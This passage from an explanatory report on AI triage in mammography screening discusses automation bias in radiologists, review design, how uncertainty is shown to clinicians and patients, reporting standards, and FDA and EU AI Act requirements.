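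These results are consistent with each other if readers question a mark more readily than its absence. In the double-reading study, second readers overturned 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. A reader can examine a marked spot and reject it, but has to search the whole image when nothing is marked.

### The number of cancers a reader expects

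Readers also adjust to how common cancer seems in their list. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists reread 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without telling them the proportion. Each result includes double reading and a consensus discussion.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
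|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study, without software | 81% | 67% |
| Study, with software | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how many cancers there were and became more willing to recall. Other differences may have contributed. The study readers were different people, they had no earlier mammograms to compare, and their false alarms did not send anyone to hospital. The software, whose recall threshold came from ordinary screening, partly reversed the increase in recalls. With it, readers withdrew 168 individual positive readings, 111 for healthy women and 57 for women with cancer, and added six.

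Cancer prevalence differs widely among the lists that triage creates. In the Johns Hopkins projection, 13% of the flagged women have cancer, compared with about 1% of the deferred women and fewer than 0.1% of the released women. Prevalence on the deferred list is therefore close to that of ordinary screening. Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if software removed half of a North American screening population, prevalence among the rest would rise only from 0.4% to 0.8%. He adds that it would be interesting to know whether readers behaved as if it were much higher.

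If a small shift of that kind lowered specificity by three percentage points among the 3,532 healthy women whom clinicians review in the projection, the programme would recall another 106 women. In the earlier plan for 10,000 women, that many extra recalls would cancel all the reading time saved.

Audits of released cases have the opposite problem, because readers miss more cancers when cancers are rarer. If auditors found only 39% of cancers, as Taib and colleagues' readers did when the software showed no mark, an audit of 3,000 mammograms that found no cancers would be consistent with about 16 cancers among the 6,394 released women, compared with the projected six.

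### Designing the review

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane describes reading the case before seeing the software's answer as the easiest protection against anchoring on that answer. Reading first is probably not enough unless the clinician also records a decision. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians reviewed each patient's details before the estimates appeared, and wrong estimates still reduced their accuracy. Vara's warnings in the German programme follow the safer order, because they appear after a radiologist has cleared a suspicious mammogram.

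A programme could also let radiologists add a recall after seeing the software's answer, but require a second radiologist to agree before they withdraw one. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, this rule would have sent 168 readings with withdrawn recalls to a second radiologist, a third of them from women with cancer.

Evidence is mixed on whether showing clinicians the reason for an answer helps them. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation* describes a simulation in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. When the software's advice was deliberately made to conflict with the evidence, automation bias occurred 36.1% of the time without explanations and about 17% with heat maps of the areas that influenced the software. Less experienced readers benefited more from the maps, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Pesapane warns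 that a heat map shows where the software found something, not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

These maps explain a diagnosis, but for a deferred case clinicians need to know why the model deferred. A blurred image calls for a new photograph, training data with few women with implants calls for a reader experienced with implants, and a risk close to the recall threshold calls for a comparison with earlier mammograms. Giving a specific reason might also stop clinicians from taking a deferral as a sign that the patient is healthy, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test this.

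Adding known cancers to an audit list raises its prevalence and lets the programme measure its readers' sensitivity. A list of 3,000 released mammograms with three cancers needs about 27 known cancers to reach a prevalence of 1%. At the German average of 67 seconds for a reviewed case, reading those 27 takes half an hour. Estimating a reader's sensitivity to within ten points takes about 80 known cancers. The programme has to remove the known cases before any letters go out, use images that the readers won't recognise, and watch for a rise in false alarms. Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, recommends a related check in which each hospital regularly tests its software on a separate set of local cases, because experienced radiologists who are used to the software performing well may not notice if it gets worse after an update (editorial quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI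 Automation Bias*).

One design gives each case to either the software or the clinician, never both. Agarwal and colleagues, economists who ran experiments with radiologists, argue for this arrangement. It removes automation bias from the cases clinicians read, provided they don't see the software's score. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) calculates from mammography data that letting software rule cases out or in can improve on radiologists alone, even when the software is no more accurate than they are. But clinicians would still know that the software had not ruled any of their cases in or out, which could change how they read them.

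Taib and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of screening designs for cancers that the software misses. Readers working alone found 71% of these cancers, while readers who saw that the software had marked nothing found 39%. If the software clears these women and no clinician reads their mammograms, the programme finds none of the cancers. Showing readers the software's answer saves little time and gives about half the benefit on these cases. A programme that has clinicians read low-risk mammograms should therefore hide the software's answer until they have recorded a decision.

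## Reporting uncertainty to clinicians, patients and regulators

Once a radiologist has recorded a decision, the software can show its own result. Its designers have to choose how much of the uncertainty to display and in what form.

### On the clinician's screen

Few tools show any uncertainty beyond the estimated risk. Of 130 data-driven decision-support tools that had reached clinics or the public by March 2024, 90 expressed uncertainty, but 68 of those gave only a probability. About six put a confidence interval around a probability or score. Riley and colleagues point out that CRASH, a head injury calculator, prints an interval with its estimate, while IMPACT, a calculator for the same kind of injury, does not.

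A probability reported alone can also be ambiguous, and adding an interval would not resolve the ambiguity. For example, BASH-GN, a tool for sleep apnoea, gives results such as "30.9%, low risk". This could mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, that this patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it affects her for 31% of the time she is asleep.

The example of the woman with an implant shows how the formats differ. Her estimated risk is 5% but could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, and her programme recalls women at 10%.

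| Format | What the radiologist sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5% | Any difference from a woman whose risk is firmly 5% |
| Interval | 5% (1% to 30%) | How much of the range counts for recall |
| Three-way label | Defer | The reason, and how suspicious the image looks |
| Distribution | A curve with about a quarter of its area above 10% | A quick answer |

The estimate that a quarter of the distribution lies above the recall threshold assumes that the patient's log-odds follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, a mean of 5% and an interval from 1% to 30% are compatible with anywhere from 2.5% to about 40% of the distribution lying above the threshold. A plot of the distribution therefore adds useful information in borderline cases, although a radiologist reading a hundred mammograms will not want to study a curve for each.

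There is little evidence on which formats clinicians understand. Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, interviewed five critical-care clinicians at a children's hospital about a model that predicts cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes. They showed three hand-drawn sketches of a patient's risk over time. The first gave the score with its margin of error, the second varied the space the marks took up, and the third varied their colour.

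All five clinicians at first preferred the plain version because it showed "what the value is and what the error is". But when they used it to discuss what they would do for the patient, they talked mainly about the score. With the version that varied the marks' size, all five discussed the score and its uncertainty together. All five distrusted the colour version, which reminded them of a faulty monitor. Clinicians therefore won't necessarily use the uncertainty in a display just because they like the display.

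The clinicians also said they would check on a patient whose risk was rising, no matter how uncertain the score was. They cared more about the source of the uncertainty, such as a sensor that had fallen off. The interviews covered preferences and trust, so they cannot show whether anyone would misread the sketches. A continuous bedside monitor also differs greatly from a single mammogram. Harrigan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people read error bars slowly and inaccurately.

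Labels are the quickest format to read, but they don't show the cut-offs used to assign them. About 65 of the 130 tools sorted patients into categories. The developers explained how they set the cut-offs for only 35 of these tools, and for 17 of those the cut-offs were arbitrary. Only one team tested how an explicit "unsure" answer affected decisions. This lack of testing matters because, in the hospital experiment on deferral messages, clinicians left out more of the treatments patients needed.

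The best way to apply this evidence to screening is probably to assign readers by label, explain any deferral in words, and show the number with its interval after the reader has assessed the case. The curve can be available with one click.

### What to tell patients

Patients who advise researchers mostly want to know how sure an estimate is. Riley and colleagues heard this in STANDING Together, a project on standards for the data behind healthcare AI, and from a group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a rare bone cancer. One member of that group recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and now wonders how reliable that figure could have been. This person thought an interval might have changed the treatment decision and would have let the family weigh the treatment's benefits against its side effects.

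The same representative called telling patients about a model's uncertainty "ethically mandatory", but accepted that some families would rather not know and that the interval may not matter to a family with only one treatment available. Riley and colleagues add the condition that the patient asks for this information.

Opponents of giving patients uncertainty intervals say that a risk already expresses uncertainty. If 30 of every 100 similar people will die within five years, nobody knows whether a given patient will be one of them. Adding an interval, they argue, can complicate a consultation for no benefit. Others worry that it could cause anxiety and loss of trust. The International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration, which advises on patient information, urges caution because uncertainty about a risk may upset people and be hard to understand. Politi and colleagues concluded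 in a review that reactions may depend on the person and on how the doctor explains the uncertainty.

Riley and colleagues want doctors to have information about uncertainty ready and to fit the explanation to the patient and the setting. They do not recommend giving patients this information by default.

A risk estimate is not always enough on its own. A risk of "30 in 100" gives the chance, but not how uncertain that estimate is. As in clinician review, the interval matters if it could change a decision. For example, it could lead a woman with an implant to have another test now instead of waiting for the next screen.

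Counts of people are usually easier to follow than percentages. Riley and colleagues suggest telling a patient with an estimated 80% risk of recurrence that, of 100 people with the same estimate, between about 78 and 100 will have a recurrence. Strictly, that range is for the average risk, and the count in any actual group of 100 would vary a little more. A doctor could tell the woman with an implant, "Of 100 women with mammograms like yours, our best estimate is that five have cancer. We have seen few women with implants, so the real figure could be from one to 30."

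A woman whose screen is cleared needs a different number. Based on the Johns Hopkins projection, her letter could say that about 1 in 1,000 women with this result have a cancer that the software missed. The letter should also say if no radiologist looked at her images.

### What a study should state

Nobody can calculate an interval for a new patient from a published score alone. Riley and colleagues want developers to also publish either the table V of variances and covariances, all the refitted models, or the original data with code. V can be easy to publish. The foot ulcer model, for example, has four coefficients, so its V contains only ten different numbers.

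Journal reviewers and clinical guideline bodies would also use this information. Riley and colleagues argue that reviewers should rate a model as having a high risk of bias if its estimates are very uncertain, especially if nobody has tested it well on new patients. In one review, 545 of 606 Covid-19 prognostic models had a high risk of bias.

A study of a tool that decides which cases clinicians read should state at least the following.

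| What to state | What can stay hidden without it |
|---|---|
| Whether the range is for a risk, a measurement or a diagnosis, and how the researchers calculated it | An ensemble's spread that looks like a confidence interval |
| The number of calibration patients with and without the disease, and where and when they were screened | A threshold that rests on about seven deaths |
| Coverage overall, among the sick and in each subgroup | Overall coverage of 91% from a tool that released 39% of the patients who died |
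| The review rate, including flagged cases and unreadable images | A fifth of eye photographs that the software rejected |
| The release miss rate and the length of follow-up | Software that found 91% of cancers at screening but 54% over 39 months |

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist for prediction-model studies, and Riley and colleagues want uncertainty reported alongside its items. The checklist includes performance estimates with confidence intervals, overall and for key subgroups. It has no item for the review rate or the release miss rate, so researchers studying a triage tool could complete it without reporting either.

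### The American draft guidance

The main US text is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It is not binding, and "should" in it means a recommendation. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency made finalising the draft a top priority for fiscal year 2027.

The FDA wants a confidence interval on every performance estimate. It also wants results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment, and for each threshold at which the software can run. The subgroups need not be large unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about them, so some of these intervals will be very wide. If a tool finds 19 of 21 cancers in a subgroup, the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 70% to 99%.

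Makers also have to account for multiple images from the same patient. A screening mammogram usually has four views, and treating them as four independent patients would make the reported interval about half as wide as it should be.

The FDA is less specific about the uncertainty of individual results. It suggests measuring how much the output changes when the same patient has the test twice, with the same operator and device or with different ones. This variation is separate from the uncertainty due to the size of the training set. It is hard to measure in mammography because, as the FDA acknowledges, a repeat X-ray means more radiation. A manufacturer could instead run the software on slightly shifted or noisier copies of the same images.

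The public summary of a device should describe "the statistical confidence level of predictions" and any other measure of uncertainty, "as applicable". The maker chooses the measure. Reporting an overall coverage of 90% would seem to satisfy that wording, even if most of the patients whose intervals missed the true result were sick.

Software that rejects poor-quality images may be excluding patients who are harder to diagnose, which makes its accuracy look better. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating accuracy as if the software had got all of them wrong. For an eye-screening tool with a sensitivity of 87.2% on the images it grades, the worst-case sensitivity is 83.7% if it rejects 4% of patients with the disease, and 68.9% if it rejects 21%. If the clinic refers the rejected patients, the screening programme does not miss them, even though the software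 did not detect their disease.

The FDA usually expects a reader study for software that helps a clinician decide, comparing clinicians' performance with and without the software. It gives more weight to the software's own accuracy when the software works more independently. A tool that clears some women itself and defers others to a clinician does both, so it needs both kinds of test.

Two smaller recommendations matter for programmes that adjust their workload. Users should be able to tell which threshold the software is using, so they can see if the release cut-off has been moved to meet a quota. And if a device carries a significant risk for some group of patients, telling users may not be enough to control it. For example, a warning in the manual would not make it acceptable to use a tool that kept missing cancers in women with biopsy clips.

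### The European AI Act

European makers have longer to prepare. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, which include AI-enabled medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, 2026) delayed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date as 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under EU safety law. The European Parliament says the delay allows time to prepare standards and support measures.

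Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers to tell users what accuracy to expect, what could reduce it and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. Article 15 requires them to state their accuracy measures in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

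None of these articles sets a coverage target, a limit on missed cases or a format for showing uncertainty. Article 14 does not require a person to look at every case, so it does not clearly rule out releasing women without a human reading. A programme that did this would have to show that its staff can notice when releases go wrong and stop them. An audit of released cases serves this purpose.

These duties could still change before they apply. The trade body MedTech Europe (2026) notes that medical technologies remain under both the AI Act and the EU's device regulations. Taylor Wessing reports that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device regulations the main framework.

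### A report line and a performance statement

Suppose that the woman with an implant attends the centre that screens 10,000 women, and that her score is 68, which is in the range for deferral. Before the reading, the radiologists see only this:

> Two radiologists must read this mammogram, at least one of them experienced with implants. The software was trained on data from few women with implants and did not classify this case. This deferral does not mean the breast is healthy.

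After each has recorded a decision, the rest appears:

> This mammogram's score is 68, which is within the deferral range of 43 to 74. The estimated risk of cancer for women with similar mammograms is 5%. The 95% interval for that risk, calculated by refitting the model on resampled patients, is 1% to 30%. The recall threshold is 10%.

The line leaves out her prediction set, which would add nothing to the deferral.

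The performance statement describes the tool as a whole and could go into a model card, the short summary of a device that the FDA suggests but does not require. Here the Johns Hopkins projection stands in for the centre's own test:

> This software releases mammograms with scores up to 42, defers those from 43 to 74 and flags those from 75. We fixed these cut-offs in advance and checked them on 10,000 women, 80 of whom had a cancer found at screening or within a year. The software released six of the 80, a release miss rate of 7.5% (95% interval 3% to 16%). Radiologists must read 36% of mammograms (35% to 37%), plus any that the software cannot process. The prediction sets contained the correct answer for 97.3% of all women (96.9% to 97.6%) but only 92.5% of women with cancer (84% to 97%). We had too few cancers in women with implants, biopsy clips or earlier breast surgery to give separate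 figures. We have not tested the software on other scanners. These results exclude radiologists' errors on the mammograms they read.

The interval for the release miss rate is two-sided, as is usual in FDA submissions, so its upper end of 16% is slightly higher than the one-sided limit of 14% in the earlier plan. If the true miss rate were 16%, the software would release about 13 women with cancer for every 10,000 screened. The centre should therefore not present the plan's 10% limit as proven.
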